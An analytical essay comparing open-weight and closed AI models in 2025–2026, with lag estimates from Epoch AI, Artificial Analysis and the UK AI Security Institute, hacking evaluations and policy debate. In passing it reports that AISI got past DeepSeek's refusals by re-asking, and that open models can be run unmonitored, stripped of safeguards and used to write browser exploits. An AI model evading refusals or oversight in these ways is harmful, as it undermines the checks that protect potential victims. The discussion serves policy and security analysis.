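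A chart in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* ranks the models differently. It plots scores based on people's votes against model size, with Gemma 4 31B at 1451, a larger 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at 1416, Qwen3.5 27B at 1404 and gpt-oss-120b at 1354. A 35-point lead means that voters would prefer Gemma's answer to the larger Qwen's about 55% of the time. Judged by which short answers people prefer, Gemma slightly improved on the best model available on one chip, though Google chose this chart for its launch.

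Gemma 4 may have added the most on phones. The E2B version scored 15 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 5 for the Gemma model it replaced, and its compressed weights fit in under 3 GB of memory. Alibaba also publishes very small models, so some of that improvement was probably already available.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. It measured capability with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model then available was not significantly better. The estimate is the average time between the two dates.

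Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model was "not significantly better", which is a generous standard. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and the open model had to beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out on 20 April 2026. Its score of 151.6 beat GPT-5 Pro (150.2), released the previous October, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model came out.

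Epoch also found that the best open model was eight points behind on average. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had put the gap at three months and about seven points. Artificial Analysis's index instead shows the gap narrowing, from about 13 points to six in the year to April 2026. Epoch's earlier figure is an average over almost three years, so it can't show whether the gap was widening or narrowing by the end of 2025.

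yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis scores to compare each record-setting open model with the earliest closed model that had reached the same level. The lag was nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. This method only measures the lag on the day of a release, when it is at its shortest. Only 23 of the 324 open models yaroslavvb tracked had set a new record, so a typical open release adds nothing to the best available.

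#### The lag in hacking

General scores may not be a good guide to dangerous skills, so the UK government's AI Security Institute tested hacking directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

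AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, the attacker must take 32 steps through a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best closed model at the time. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks, and a model can stall in them because it can't hack or can't follow a long plan.

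Overall, the results put open models four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also warned that the results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

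Open models still trailed the leading models in autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, was six to seven months behind. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American test that The Decoder reported, but it was still far behind the leaders.

| Estimate | Skill | Open models behind the figure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
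| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models from January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

#### Whether gpt-oss or Gemma shortened it

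Every open model named in the table is Chinese. Epoch's calculation uses only the best open model on each day, and by its current scores gpt-oss-120b was never the best. Gemma 4 31B has no Epoch score, but on the Artificial Analysis index it was at least eight points behind the leading open model. If OpenAI and Google had released no open models, the 2026 estimates would have been the same, unless the releases helped or provoked the Chinese developers.

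gpt-oss brought people with a single chip closer to the leading closed models by three months at most. On Epoch's scores, the first closed model to beat gpt-oss-120b was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, so these users were eight months behind when gpt-oss came out. With Magistral Small, an open model from Mistral that fits on the same chip, they would have been almost eleven months behind, because closed models had passed its score of 133.2 in September 2024. The gain was smaller if one of the many models Epoch hasn't scored was better than Magistral. People who could run Qwen3-235B were under four months behind throughout.

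### Other ways a release spreads capability

A model that never tops a ranking can still teach rivals something or reach new users.

Artificial Analysis found the architecture of gpt-oss "fairly standard". The larger model uses only 4.4% of its parameters for each token and the smaller one 17.2%, so rivals might have learned that OpenAI thinks bigger models should use a smaller share. But DeepSeek R1, which uses 5.5%, had already been published. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka works out that the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 includes about 550 million parameters for reading images. He also notes that Google's reported scores are close to those Alibaba reported for Qwen3.5 27B, so a rival had little reason to copy the design.

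OpenAI withheld the base version of gpt-oss, but within about two weeks Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell, had used a small amount of extra training to turn gpt-oss-20b back into something like a base model. A base model continues any text it is given and doesn't behave like an assistant. Morris's model was a reconstruction, not OpenAI's original.

Other developers can train their own models on the reasoning that gpt-oss displays. Nvidia researchers used gpt-oss-120b to write more than seven million solutions to mathematics problems, and published them in late 2025 as the Nemotron-Math dataset. Anyone can train on it, including Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

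DeepSeek and Alibaba were already publishing models with visible reasoning, so full solutions were available, but gpt-oss could add shorter ones. It used 21 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, a quarter of what o4-mini needed and half of what o3 needed. A developer that taught its model to reason as briefly could serve it more cheaply. Chinese developers show little sign of having learned this from gpt-oss. In April 2026 Qwen3.5 27B still used two and a half times as many tokens as Gemma 4 31B, and GLM-4.7 used four times as many.

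In October 2025, researchers from Google and Yale University described a 27-billion-parameter model for analysing cells, built on Gemma 2. It predicted that a particular drug would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, and laboratory tests on human cells supported the prediction. The advance came from an open model, but Google was a partner and could have supplied a private one. The clearest benefits of open release are probably in work by hospitals and universities that never dealt with Google, which is much harder to trace.

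Four hosting companies had gpt-oss running within a day of its release. The median price for the larger model was $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens, about a sixth or a seventh of o4-mini's prices. Artificial Analysis counts ten providers for Gemma 4 31B but only two for the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, though GLM-4.5-Air is older and its developer has replaced it. Hosts seem quicker to offer a leading American firm's model, so it reaches companies that would never look for a Chinese one.

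Artificial Analysis also credits gpt-oss-20b, xAI's Grok 4 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano with cutting the price of moderately capable models by half or more in the third quarter of 2025. Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 nano are closed models, so cheap AI would have spread that autumn without gpt-oss, though a little more slowly.

If gpt-oss had provoked Chinese developers to respond, their best open models should have improved faster after August 2025, but at first they didn't. On Epoch's scores, Kimi K2 Thinking matched Qwen3-235B's July score in November, and DeepSeek V3.2 was less than a point higher in December. Progress then picked up. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, but by then there were many newer models to respond to.

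Other developers were more plausibly responding to gpt-oss when they released small models, a category in which gpt-oss had taken the lead. By April 2026 five laboratories were competing with models that use three or four billion parameters per token, and Alibaba's was the best of them. But Alibaba had released a model of this kind in April 2025, before OpenAI did, so gpt-oss did not prompt it to start making them.

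### Whether the releases make dangerous skills easier to get

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Once a closed model can break into a new kind of system, defenders have a few months to use that model before anyone can break in with an open one, without being monitored or banned. A shorter lag gives defenders less time. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox users are safe from such an attack only if they get the update first.

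People who worry about counter-releases argue that each one adds to this pressure, but on the evidence so far, the danger from leading firms' open models comes mostly from what they might release next. The model that attacked Firefox was Zhipu's, and no open model from OpenAI or Google comes close to it at hacking. In biology, OpenAI's own tests found little marginal risk from gpt-oss.

The argument that these releases spread capabilities is stronger for small models. An attacker can run gpt-oss-20b on a laptop without leaving records, whereas renting a strong open model from a host creates records and puts the attacker's account at risk. The leading firms' releases also improved the available small models more than the large ones. I doubt this matters much yet, because renting is cheap and hosts' checks are loose.

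Each of AISI's 100-million-token network attacks would have cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' own prices. AISI got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again. An attacker who can use DeepSeek V4 Pro at that price gains little from a private copy of gpt-oss-20b, which is far weaker.

Supporters of American open models argue that these releases make the world safer by displacing worse-tested models. Hedlin thinks American developers are better placed to learn how to remove dangerous abilities from a model and to build safeguards that users can't easily strip out. The United States could then share those methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also argues that a treaty on open models would be easier to negotiate if both countries had strong ones, since each would give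 up something comparable.

Displacing Chinese models reduces some harms but not others. If a company builds a customer service agent on gpt-oss instead of DeepSeek, outsiders are less likely to hijack it, which makes the company's customers safer. But somebody who wants to attack a hospital will pick whichever model is best at it and easiest to strip of safeguards. Displacement also requires people to switch from Chinese models, and most gpt-oss users seem to have come from older Western ones.

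### The pace of competition

Open models can also push the leading firms to train faster, because a better flagship is the quickest way to restore a shrinking lead. Firms in a hurry have less time for safety tests. Kimi and DeepSeek added to this pressure by raising the level of the best free model. Since gpt-oss and Gemma did not raise that level, they added almost none.

The lag matters more if the leaders try to slow down together, as Amodei proposed in September 2026. Open models are four months behind, but they would probably need longer than that to catch up during a pause. On Epoch's scores, the best open model gained 11.7 points in the 15 months between DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.6. At that rate, closing an eight-point gap takes about ten months. It could take longer, because Chinese developers who train on the leaders' outputs would have nothing newer to learn from. It could also take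 less time if the pause sent researchers and customers to the leaders' competitors.

Hedlin's proposals would change this calculation much more than gpt-oss did. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to pay only once the models are delivered. He also suggests that the leading firms sell American open-model developers the right to train on their best models' outputs. If that worked, an American open model could trail those best models by a few weeks or months, and anyone could download it, including developers in China. The safety standards would then have to provide the protection that the lag between closed and open models provides now.
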